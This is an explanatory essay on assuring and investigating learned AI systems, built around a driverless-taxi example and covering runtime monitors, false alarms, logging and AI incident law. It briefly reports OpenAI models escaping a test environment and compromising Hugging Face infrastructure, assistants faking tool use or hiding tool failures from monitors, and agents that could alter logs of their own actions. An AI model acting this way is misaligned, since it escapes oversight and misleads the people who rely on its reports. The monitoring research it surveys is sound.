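The reviewers also wanted a justification for how long the case would remain valid and a description of the behaviour that would invalidate it. They considered this a fundamental concern because the developer is working to increase some of the abilities that would undermine the case, since those abilities also make a model more useful.

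It was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case for any release decision or only as a research exercise, and the missing documents may exist inside the company. The reviewers regarded the gaps as typical of the field. A developer could fill most of them without understanding the model's inner workings, since defining a system, a setting and a level of harm only requires writing them down. Barrett and colleagues also argued that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision, which is relevant to whether approval should require understanding the model.

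### A register of remaining unknowns

Even a complete assurance case leaves some things unknown. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, Dykstra (2026) proposes recording them in a *residual unknown register*, which lists whatever remains untested, unverified, unexplained or outside the evidence. Each entry relates to a particular claim, has an owner, and triggers a response, such as further tests, a narrower release or a decision by someone more senior. Entries may also expire, because an unknown that is tolerable in an emergency may be unacceptable in permanent operation.

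The taxi company's register might begin like this:

| Unknown | Owner | Restriction for now | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing water: three test trips, all successful | Head of testing | No trips during flood warnings | 4 weeks |
| Dirty lenses: no records from the tests | Sensor team | Staff clean lenses before each shift | 8 weeks |
| Two cases of sudden braking on one street, cause unknown | Software team | Taxis avoid that street | 2 weeks |

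Three successful trips through standing water are weak evidence, as were the π0.5 robots' successes in three homes. An engineer can make this entry by counting how often each condition occurred in the tests, without suspecting that water is dangerous. But somebody must have labelled the trips for standing water, and Dykstra accepts that any such register will be incomplete.

Dykstra also suggests checking whether an organisation can tell when its evidence is out of date. An auditor changes something, such as a software component or a permission, and measures how long the organisation takes to recognise which claims no longer hold. Suppose a supplier alters the taxis' camera software on Monday and the company finds out on Friday. At 5,000 trips a week, the taxis will have made about 2,900 trips without a valid assurance case. The proposal is still a framework, and Dykstra leaves open how to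 measure whether it works.

### Releasing in stages

A company can also start with a small service and expand it if the results are good. Dykstra mentions staged deployment as one safeguard for actions that are hard to reverse.

Starting small greatly reduces the harm a weakness does before anyone can act on it, though discovering the weakness takes just as many trips. In the earlier example, the taxi fails on 1 trip in 20,000 because of floods, so the first such failure comes after 20,000 trips on average, whatever the size of the service. That takes less than seven hours at 500,000 trips a week and four weeks at 5,000 trips a week. If the company then needs a week to identify the problem and respond, the large service will have about 25 more flood failures in that time, and the small one will have an average of 0.25.

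The benefit of starting with a small service depends on it running in the same conditions as the large one. A company that starts in summer, on wide streets with good drainage, will learn little about floods. It should treat a move into new conditions as a new stage, even if the number of trips stays the same.

Before the software drives any passengers, the company can run it in *shadow mode*, in which it receives real camera images and proposes actions while a person drives. Engineers then compare the proposals with what happened. However, the proposals never affect the car, so if the driver slows down well before the water, engineers won't see what the software would have done after arriving too fast.

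### Estimating performance by situation

Data from shadow mode or an early stage are most useful when engineers divide them by situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) did this for a detector of people and vehicles on a large collection of driving images. The detector found 65 percent of the people both overall and in clear daytime scenes, but 58 percent on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

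Their method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real counts, so that a few cases cannot produce an extreme estimate. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector succeeded in 5 of 22 cases, so its estimated success rate is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 25 percent. The method also reports the imaginary cases' share of the total as the uncertainty, here 2/24, or 8 percent. For trucks on foggy nights, the researchers had only one case, which the detector missed. The estimate is then 1/3, with an uncertainty of 2/3 because almost nothing is known about that condition.

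The sample is only 22 people, but if the detector really found 65 percent of people in such fog, the chance that it would find five or fewer of them would be below 1 in 10,000. That calculation assumes the 22 are independent, which may be wrong because some may have appeared in the same picture. Even so, the result is strong enough to justify keeping a car off the road in fog at dawn until engineers have collected more images.

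The estimates also depend on identifying the situation correctly. When the system is only 80 percent sure that it is in fog, Herd and colleagues count a failure as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 in the alternative situation. When they moved some clear-day results into other situations to imitate labelling errors, the estimates for rarely seen situations became too optimistic. By their formula, mislabelling 1 percent of the 4,242 clear-day cases as foggy would raise the estimate for fog from 25 to about 51 percent.

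### Monitors and false alarms

Limits protect people only if the system detects when it has reached them. A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs during use and detects signs that the model is outside the conditions its makers assured it for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors by what they check. A domain monitor compares measurements such as position or speed with the operational design domain. An unfamiliarity monitor compares the input with the training data. A behaviour monitor checks the model's internal activity or output for signs of error.

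Some behaviour monitors are simple rules. Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* describes one for a program that finds cars in video. If the program detects a car in one frame, not in the next, and again in the one after, it has almost certainly made a mistake. The rule can then trigger a correction or return control to a person.

Most unfamiliarity monitors produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores each taxi trip. The scores of ordinary trips and of trips with a flooded underpass both follow bell curves of the same width, but the flooded trips score three standard deviations higher on average. This would be an excellent monitor by the usual standard, because a random flooded trip would outscore a random ordinary one 98 percent of the time. In a week with 500,000 trips, 50 of them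 flooded, the choice of threshold has these results:

| Share of ordinary trips that trigger an alarm | False alarms | Floods detected | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 48 | 2 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 37 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 23 | 27 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 12 | 38 |

At the 1 percent setting, the monitor raises more than 130 false alarms for every flood it detects. At the strictest setting, four alarms in five are still false, and the monitor misses three-quarters of the floods. False alarms outnumber detections because floods are rare. If 1 trip in 100 were flooded, the monitor at the 1 percent setting would detect about 3,750 floods a week and raise 4,950 false alarms.

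People who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop paying attention. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, lists this alert fatigue among the critical problems practitioners report.

Researchers often summarise a detector by the probability that it scores an unfamiliar case higher than a familiar one, which hides these trade-offs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for agents that learn by trial and error, therefore recommends deciding whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most before choosing a detector. *RAPT* (2026), which introduces a detector for humanoid robots, uses the more demanding measure of how many anomalies are detected when only 0.5 percent of normal episodes trigger an alarm. In simulation, its detector caught 34 percentage points more of the anomalies than the strongest alternative.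 For the taxi service, even a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent would mean 2,500 false alarms a week.

Dario and colleagues measured the trade-off between catching errors and rejecting correct results for a program that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The program was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 simulated images. They added a domain monitor that checked the aircraft's position and angle, an unfamiliarity monitor that measured four properties of the image, such as brightness, and a behaviour monitor that checked activity inside the network. Together, the monitors reduced the errors let through to 10.5 percent of all images, but they also rejected correct results on 31.1 percent of all images.

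The monitors halved the errors largely by rejecting 40.8 percent of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have reduced the errors let through to 12.0 percent. The program was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the images that passed all three monitors. However, the unfamiliarity monitor was deliberately simple, and a domain monitor is meant to enforce stated limits, not to predict errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

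### Can a monitor recognise what nobody foresaw?

Developers can check a monitor only on conditions that somebody thought of, so it has the same weakness as the tests it stands in for. If nobody thinks of floods, for example, the developers won't find out whether the monitor reacts to them.

One reply is that the monitor's task is easier than the model's. A taxi can stop before a flooded underpass if its monitor detects that the scene differs from the training data, without having to identify the water or measure its depth. Hodge and colleagues similarly argue that an autonomous system should at least identify unfamiliar scenarios and ideally recover from them.

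In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors for language models can catch kinds of failure that were missing from their training data. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. When they set it to flag 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations, it caught 38.8 percent of the excluded failures on average. The average rose to 45.7 percent when they added two detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One measures how badly a language model predicts the text, and the other measures how far the guard model's internal activity is from its activity on safe training conversations.

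Detection of attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers rose from 46.3 to 70.0 percent. But no method caught more than 3 percent of cases in which an assistant pretended to use a tool that did not exist or hid a tool's failure. Only a few words in those conversations are unusual, so averaging the prediction errors over the whole text hides them.

The detector based on internal activity also flagged 98.4 percent of harmless conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili. It recognised that the input was unfamiliar, as the reply requires, but the input was harmless. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to its reference data, it flagged only 7.6 percent. Developers can therefore remove a common false alarm by adding a few examples, once they have established that the inputs causing it are harmless.

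*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such uneven results. A program trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If an aeroplane happens to have features that the program associates with dogs, the program will confidently label it a dog. The researchers used 14 image models to test detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty. When set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average.

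Training a model on examples of "anything else" helps it detect unfamiliar inputs only if they resemble those examples. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The model then correctly treated bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

The runway experiment shows the same problem in a simpler monitor. Adding a medium "frosted" blur to the images nearly doubled the program's errors, to 38.6 percent. But the unfamiliarity monitor rejected 19.4 percent of the images with the blur and 19.1 percent without it. The blur evidently had little effect on the four properties the monitor measured. Strong random noise did affect those properties, and the monitor rejected every image that had it.

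A monitor that perfectly detected unfamiliar conditions would still miss some failures and raise some false alarms, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains. Such a monitor would stop a taxi in new situations that it could have handled and let it continue in an ordinary street that it had misread. In tests on the robot model π0.5, reported in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five unfamiliarity detectors recognised failures with balanced accuracies of 0.54 to 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly passed, so guessing would score 0.5.

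Recognising an unfamiliar scene can be easier than handling it, but current detectors are unreliable. A company can therefore use one as an extra safeguard, but should not rely on it to cover every condition that its tests left out.

### Stopping or handing over

After an alarm, the system needs a fallback. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose adjusting the fallback to the situation. In their example, a care robot is told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, so the system cancels that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still within the robot's domain, so the robot may use it at a lower speed. If conditions are outside the domain, the system can restrict the plan further or hand control to a person.

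A fallback can also fail. Suppose the taxi company uses the 1 percent alarm setting and stopping prevents a failure in 90 percent of the floods the monitor detects. The taxis still fail in half of the missed floods, so there are about 10 flood failures a week instead of 25. But each of the 5,000 false alarms now causes a needless stop, some in fast traffic or on a level crossing. If more than about 1 in 330 of those stops causes an accident, the monitor causes more accidents than the 15 failures it prevents. The company can reduce this danger by having the taxi slow down after a weak alarm and stop only after a strong one.

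Handing over to a person takes time. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 170 metres in the ten seconds a remote operator might need to understand the scene, so the taxi needs a safe way to slow down or wait until the operator is ready. Dykstra adds that a person who sees only a generated summary and an "approve" button cannot take real responsibility, and needs enough evidence, time and authority to choose differently.

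### Records for a later investigation

If a failure still occurs, investigators can use only what the company recorded. They need at least five kinds of record, each with its own drawbacks.

| Record | What investigators can do with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Run the same model again | Archiving every version; a supplier may refuse access |
| Inputs, such as camera images | Reproduce the failure | Storage and loss of privacy |
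| Intermediate outputs, such as detected objects and planned paths | Find the stage at which the error appeared | Building the recording into the software in advance |
| Environment, such as weather, roadworks and map version | Compare the trip with similar ones | Extra sensors, data feeds and labelling |
| Operator actions and what the operator could see | Separate the person's part from the model's | Surveillance of staff |

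These records need very different amounts of storage. Suppose each taxi has eight cameras that each produce 10 megabits of compressed video a second. A 20-minute trip then fills 12 gigabytes, and 500,000 trips a week fill 6 million gigabytes. A list of 100 detected objects, recorded ten times a second at 50 bytes per object, takes about 60 megabytes per trip. Recording all the activity inside the neural network would take far more space than the video. The company usually doesn't need to store that activity, because engineers can recreate it from the inputs and the archived model if they have also recorded any random choices the software made.

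Environmental records are easy to neglect because they often belong to other departments. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Monitoring detects a sudden drop in visits from younger users. The cause could be a harmless marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale that requires retraining the model, or a fault in the shop's own data processing. The model's inputs look much the same in all three cases, so an engineer needs records of campaigns, outside events and processing errors to tell them apart.

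For AI agents that can change files and settings, Dykstra also wants the log kept outside the agent's control. Otherwise the agent could alter the evidence of its own actions, by mistake or after an attacker has manipulated the agent. Keeping the log separate takes extra engineering work. The log should also include which tools the agent used and what authority it had.

A company can save storage by keeping only the 30 seconds of video before each alarm. At the 1 percent setting, this would reduce 6 petabytes a week to about 1.5 terabytes. But the company would have no video of the 13 floods that the monitor misses, and on those trips both the model and its safeguard may have failed. Collisions and hard braking can trigger recordings too, but a taxi that strands its passengers in shallow water may trigger neither. Keeping all video for three days would give passengers time to report such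 a failure before the recording is deleted. This would take about 2.6 petabytes of storage at any time, and the company would always hold three days of video of everyone the taxis pass.

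## What people ask when a model fails, and whether they need it

A driverless taxi enters a flooded underpass and stalls with two passengers inside. The company has kept the video, the software version and a log of the remote operator's actions. Several people want to know what happened, but they need different answers, and only some need to know why the model drove into the water.

### Who asks, and what would satisfy them

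| Who asks | What they have to do | What they need to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Get the passengers out | How deep the water is and whether the car can reverse | Minutes |
| Manager | Stop the other taxis or let them run | How many other trips could fail in the same way | Hours |
| Regulator | Restrict the service or leave it alone | Whether every car with this software has the weakness, and whether the company knew | Days to months |
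| Engineer | Repair the software | A cause that predicts other failures | Weeks |
| Passengers | Claim compensation and decide whether to ride again | Who is responsible, and whether it will happen again | Months |

Only the engineer needs a full explanation of the failure. The manager can close every underpass until the rain stops, which protects passengers whether the model misread a reflection or used an old map. A regulator can also act before anyone has found the cause, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026.

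Even the passengers may be able to win compensation without knowing the cause of the failure. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) points out that under American product liability law, a person injured by a poor design can recover damages without showing how the maker arrived at it. The law puts the burden of testing on manufacturers because they have the expertise.

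The same paper, by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, identifies three conditions under which society usually expects an explanation. The decision must have affected someone other than the person who made it, knowing whether it was a mistake must be of some use, and there must be some reason to suspect that it was. One observation can be reason enough, such as an autonomous car veering off an empty road. The flooded taxi meets all three conditions. A taxi that takes a route two minutes slower than the best one hardly meets the second.

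Explanations also take time away from other work. In an example from Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Hospitals therefore ask new doctors to explain their decisions to senior ones, and ask experienced doctors for much less explanation.

### Why this and not that

People who ask why an event happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected, and seldom want a list of everything that led to it. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) write the question a user might ask about a robot's plan as "Why π and not π′?", where π is the chosen plan and π′ is an alternative. Doshi-Velez and colleagues include two such contrasts among the questions a useful explanation can answer: whether changing one factor would have changed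 the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently.

The right answer depends on what the failure is compared with. The taxi may have entered the underpass instead of stopping because its detector classified the water as wet asphalt. It may have stalled, although another taxi got through ten minutes earlier, because the water had since risen by 20 centimetres. It may have gone in where a human driver turned back because the driver had seen another car stall, a clue the software does not use. All three answers can be true, but knowing that the water rose would do little to help an engineer repair the detector.

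The company cannot answer any of these questions with a failure rate. Suppose it replies that its taxis fail on 1 trip in 20,000. That figure applied equally to the taxi that stalled and to the one that got through, so it cannot explain why only one of them stalled. An insurer could use the figure to estimate how many failures to expect.

### Experiments on wanting and using explanations

*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 186 participants watched 16 videos of robots in seven types of situation, including successes, errors and tasks the robot was unable to do. After each video, they indicated whether and how the robot should communicate. An explanation of the robot's behavior was among the two highest-rated responses except when the robot had simply done its job. Participants considered apologies and requests for help suitable in far fewer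 situations. Their general attitude to robots made no significant difference.

The ratings are good evidence that people want explanations when something goes wrong. But they do not show how much an explanation would have helped the participants, because the participants were watching videos and gave up nothing by asking for one.

To measure that directly, Das and colleagues simulated a robot that carries objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and made it fail for six reasons with each of five objects. Seventy non-experts first tried to diagnose six failures from pictures alone, then twelve more with the type of explanation the researchers had assigned them. They had to identify the cause and the remedy.

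If an object was hidden behind another, the shortest explanation was only that the robot could not find it. Other versions added the reason (the object was hidden), the last step the robot had completed, or both. A control group received no explanation.

Participants who learned why an action had failed improved more at diagnosis than the control group or those who learned only which action had failed. Knowing the last completed step also helped. Explanations that gave both the reason and the last completed step worked best, especially for faults inside the robot that the pictures didn't show. The benefits were less clear when participants had to choose a remedy, although those who received reasons still improved more than the control group.

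The researchers then trained a model to write such explanations from the robot's internal data and tested it in an office, which was not in its training data. It produced exactly the right explanation 82 percent of the time, on average over ten training runs. In a second experiment with 41 people, explanations from the best version helped with diagnosis about as much as those the researchers had written by hand. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

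The explanations were accurate because Das and colleagues had staged every failure and so knew its cause. They chose causes that an ordinary person could understand and fix, and left unknown errors for later work. When a learned model fails in a situation nobody foresaw, investigators can usually say which action failed but not why, and the reason was the part of the explanation that helped these participants most.

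A robot can also give its reason before it fails. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed another 186 people videos of a robot packing gearbox parts while an experimenter interfered, for example by moving the bin of screws. One version of the robot said only that it could not complete its task. Another named the step that had failed. A third continuously checked the assumptions behind its plan and announced a problem as soon as one of them stopped being true.

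Participants rated the third version as more intelligent and trustworthy, and its explanations as clearer and better timed. That version also gave more informative reasons, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from speaking early and how much from saying more. Engineers had written each check by hand, so the robot could warn early only about problems they had anticipated.

### Explanations that mislead

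An explanation can satisfy people without giving them useful information. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment with three simulated robots that crossed a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only its numerical estimates of how good each possible action was. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers meant or which action each belonged to.

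People with and without a background in AI both trusted this robot more than they had reason to. Those with a background associated numbers with logical thinking, and many expected they could act on the numbers later. Those without one couldn't understand the numbers and took that as a sign that the robot was intelligent. But nobody could have learned from the numbers why the robot preferred one action to another, or why it failed. A company that wants to know whether an explanation works should therefore have people use it to predict the next failure, as well as asking them whether they found it helpful.

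Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that the same explanation can raise or lower confidence. Their program scored how positive or negative a piece of writing was and showed the score on a dial. Some users saw only the dial, and others also saw each word coloured by its contribution to the score. In the main experiment, 41 people wrote about an emotional experience and rated the program's accuracy.

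In Springer and Whittaker's statistical model, colouring the words changed the accuracy rating by about −1.4 + 1.06d, where d is the gap, in points on the researchers' scale, between the program's judgement of the writing and the user's own. The colours lowered the rating by 1.4 points when the program and the user agreed exactly, had no net effect at a gap of 1.3, and raised it by about 1.8 points at a gap of 3.

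Users who had been content with the result began to notice mistakes. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw the program count "thrilled" as very positive. Users who disagreed with the result could see that the program was at least reacting to their words.

The loss of confidence was partly deserved, since the program's expected error was about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The gain in confidence is more worrying, because it occurred among people who had just seen the program get their mood wrong. People who ask for an explanation after a failure are in the same position. The experiment was small and little was at stake, but it suggests that an explanation can restore confidence in a system that nobody has repaired.

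### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is 2 days for widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The initial report may be incomplete.

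The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who overwrites the failed version with a retrained one could break this rule.

A link between the system and the harm triggers a report, and that link is easier to establish than a cause inside the model. A provider may be able to show that its program delayed an ambulance by ranking an emergency call too low, without knowing why the program ranked it that way. Similarly, Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, but the explanation has to cover only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

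Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. However, the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113* postpones the sections that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties to report and explain will probably have little practical effect before those dates. They will not apply directly to driverless taxis, because the Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle legislation.

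Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under the EU AI Act to report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the European regulators. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

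In the United States, a carmaker must notify the federal road safety agency within five working days of determining that its vehicles have a safety-related defect, and must describe the defect and the events that led to that conclusion. This works well for a mechanical defect such as a cracked axle. With a learned model, the company can argue that one flooded taxi is within the expected failure rate and doesn't show a defect, in which case the five-day period never starts. Separate federal rules require reports of certain crashes whether or not anyone has found a defect.

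### What an answer costs

Suppose a model makes 10 million decisions a day and fails on one in a million, which is 10 failures a day or 70 a week. If each investigation takes 40 hours, 50 full-time investigators can complete 50 a week, ignoring holidays. The backlog grows by 20 cases a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. At that point, a new failure waits about 21 weeks before anyone investigates it.

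To keep up, the company needs 70 investigators or a failure rate below 1 in 1.4 million. Better reliability may not reduce the work for long. If engineers make the model ten times as reliable and its use grows tenfold, there will still be 70 failures a week.

The company can reduce this work by sorting failures by cause. Suppose 60 of the 70 match a cause that investigators already know, which takes two hours to confirm, and 10 are new. The week's work falls from 2,800 hours to 520, which 13 people can do. But if investigators match one in ten of the 60 to the wrong cause, six people a week receive a false explanation and the real causes of those failures remain unknown.

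After sorting, most of the work comes from failures with new causes, and new environments tend to bring more of them. If the company takes the model into another country and 30 of the 70 weekly failures now have new causes, the work rises to 1,280 hours a week and needs 32 people. The company cannot count on investigators running out of new causes in an unbounded environment, as they eventually would in a closed one.

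Investigating only a random sample of failures also saves money. If 5 percent of failures share a cause, a sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. That may be enough for the engineer and the manager, but a person whose case is not in the sample gets no answer.

Investigators also have to reconstruct the environment. By the time they reach the underpass, the water has drained away. The video lets them reproduce the mistake, but to find out whether the reflection of a street lamp caused it, they have to rebuild the scene in a simulator without the reflection. If they don't know the water's depth, the lamp's brightness or how dirty the lens was, and each has three plausible values, there are 27 versions to build. The model might enter the water in 15 of them, which would leave several possible causes.

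Suppose the investigators conclude that the taxi enters standing water whenever the water reflects a street lamp. This claim covers underpasses they have not seen, so it needs its own evidence. If the taxi failed all of 60 randomly chosen tests with reflections, the investigators could be 95 percent confident, by the 3/n rule, that the explanation holds in at least 95 percent of such cases. Another 60 tests without reflections, all successful, would show that the taxi rarely fails in those conditions.

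So the engineers need 120 tests to support this one explanation, and the results apply only to the kinds of lamp and road used in the tests. If the next city has different street lighting, they have to test the explanation again. The unbounded range of environments therefore limits what engineers can conclude from an explanation, as it does with a test score.

### Is proven reliability enough?

Some philosophers and engineers doubt that these explanations are worth the effort. The philosopher Alex John London argued this about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. Theories about how treatments work have also often turned out to be wrong. London therefore prefers carefully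 gathered evidence that a system is accurate to a plausible account of how it works.

Wiesbrock takes a similar view of testing. Testers can probably always find some mistake, such as a panda labelled as a gibbon, but an image model is still useful if it is wrong less often than the alternatives. On this reasoning, the flooded taxi is one of the failures to be expected at a rate of 1 in 20,000.

This argument is strong when conditions stay the same, as when a drug trial supports giving a fixed compound to patients like those in the trial. But a taxi company may change its software every month and open in a new city every year. Suppose two taxi models each fail on 1 trip in 20,000. One fails at random, regardless of conditions. The other, like the taxi in the earlier examples, fails in half of all flooded underpasses and nowhere else. In a city where 1 trip in 100 meets a flooded underpass,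 the first model still fails on 1 trip in 20,000, but the second fails on 1 trip in 200. Somebody who knows only the original failure rate can't tell which model the company has.

The company should measure the rate again in the new city, as London's supporters could reply, but it may do so in the dry season and see no floods. If it knows that water is the problem, it can keep its taxis out of underpasses from the first wet day.

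The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts plausible stories but comes to a different conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she considers explanations that come from training a simpler model to imitate the original. If the imitation agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, it misdescribes it in the other 10 percent, so a user cannot rely on either model. For important decisions, Rudin wants people to use models that they can understand from the start. She argues that such models are often about as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and previous convictions. This is much harder to achieve with the camera images that a taxi uses, although Rudin also describes early work on interpretable image models.

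In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) focus more on the person who approves a model. They warn that a well-written assurance case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because developers work under increasing time pressure and use AI to generate safety documents.

Their remedy is a written statement in which decision-makers show that they understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and the choice of how to frame it. They have to show that they can explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

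The researchers tried this on an invented company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. The exercise led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. However, they have not yet run the tests they designed of a decision-maker's understanding, so there is no evidence that the method would expose a manager who understands too little.

Barrett and colleagues accept simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand, and do not ask for a full account of the model's inner workings. "The taxis fail in standing water" could be one such simplification, if tests support it. This seems to be the level of explanation a manager needs to decide where the taxis may go, and an engineer can test the claim without knowing which parameters cause the failures.

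A measured failure rate will satisfy nearly everyone deciding whether to use a parcel sorter in one warehouse. Anyone who extends a driverless taxi service beyond the conditions in its test sample has to rely on some belief about what makes the model fail, and it is better to state that belief and test it.

### Do people hold machines to a higher standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics ask more of machines than of people. A judge or a driver can explain a decision by giving reasons, and nobody demands an account of what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues think the same general kind of explanation should be enough for a machine.

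Doshi-Velez and colleagues also recommended holding AI systems, for now, to a standard similar to the one for people. The law usually requires a person to explain whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. They thought engineers could generally provide this for an AI system too, though sometimes only with a lot of work. They noted that people are notoriously inaccurate in explaining their own past decisions, so the human standard is not especially high.

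Some evidence suggests that people judge machines differently from humans. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 684 people read about an assistant at work, described as either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general when it was a human.

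The study was about moral blame in an invented story, and an earlier experiment by the same researchers found no such difference when participants judged only chatbot assistants or only human assistants as a group. Still, the study suggests that one flooded taxi could damage the reputation of unrelated systems.

It is reasonable to judge other taxis that run the same software by one taxi's failure, though not all AI systems. This is probably the best reply to Zerilli and colleagues. A human driver who misjudges floods might make 20 trips a week, while the same weakness in shared software affects all 500,000 of the company's weekly trips. It is therefore worth spending far more to find the cause of the software's failure than the cause of the driver's.

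People also know roughly how other people fail. An examiner can license a driver after a short test because someone who handles one crossing well can usually handle a similar one. This inference is less reliable for a learned model, as Kelly and colleagues found with their variants of easy questions. Investigators can also rerun a model repeatedly with one detail changed, but they cannot do this with a driver. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations, and see consequences for automated transport.

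These replies justify a more thorough inquiry after a machine's failure than after a person's, but they don't justify keeping a safer system off the road until the inquiry is finished. Suppose human drivers would injure ten people a week on the trips that the taxis make, and the taxis injure two. If the regulator suspends the whole service for ten weeks while engineers look for the cause, and the passengers go back to human drivers, 80 more people will be injured. Closing only the underpasses that flood would instead delay some passengers by a few minutes.

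## Finding out why a learned model failed

With the underpasses closed, the taxi company's engineers can look for the cause of the flood failures while the rest of the service keeps running. They start with quick checks on one recorded trip, then experiment on altered scenes, and then examine the training data and the model's internals. Finally, they test their explanation on floods they didn't use to develop it.

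### Reproducing the failure

The engineers run the archived software, version 14, on the video from the trip, and it again plans a path through the water. They repeat the run 20 times with slightly different timing and get the same plan every time. If the software had stopped at the water's edge, they would have had to look for a cause outside the video, such as an overheated computer or a message that arrived late.

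A language model fails less predictably, because it chooses its words partly at random. Investigators can therefore rerun the same model until it succeeds, then compare the successful run with the failed one to find where the failed one went wrong, as *HPFA* (2026) describes. If the model succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p runs on average, or 20 runs for a task it completes one time in 20. The method can't help with a failure that happens every time, and the two runs may differ at many steps that didn't affect the outcome.

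### Finding the part that made the mistake

The taxi's software has a detector, which labels surfaces and objects, and a separate planner, which uses the labels to choose a path. The log shows that the detector labelled the water "wet asphalt" and that the planner chose a path that would have been sensible on wet asphalt. To check whether the detector is at fault, the engineers change its label to "standing water" and rerun the planner 20 times. It stops the car every time.

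*GraphTracer* (2025) uses the same test to define the root cause of a failure in AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. A piece of information is a root cause if correcting it makes the failure disappear. The root cause may come long before the visible error. For example, an agent may write a wrong conclusion because it copied a wrong figure ten steps earlier.

*MemTrace* (2026) applies a similar approach to systems that store facts for a language model and retrieve them later. Its researchers added recording code to each system to trace a wrong answer to the earliest operation that determined it, such as a faulty memory update or retrieval. They concentrated on failures with a single source.

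Automatic tools for diagnosing failed runs are improving, but the work "still largely relies on human engineers", as Bakish, Dudai and colleagues wrote in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026). They had a language model turn the log of a failed run into a graph of which steps influenced which, then search the graph for the critical error. With several different models, this worked better than using less structured forms of the log. A company's chance of explaining a failure therefore depends partly on how it organises its records.

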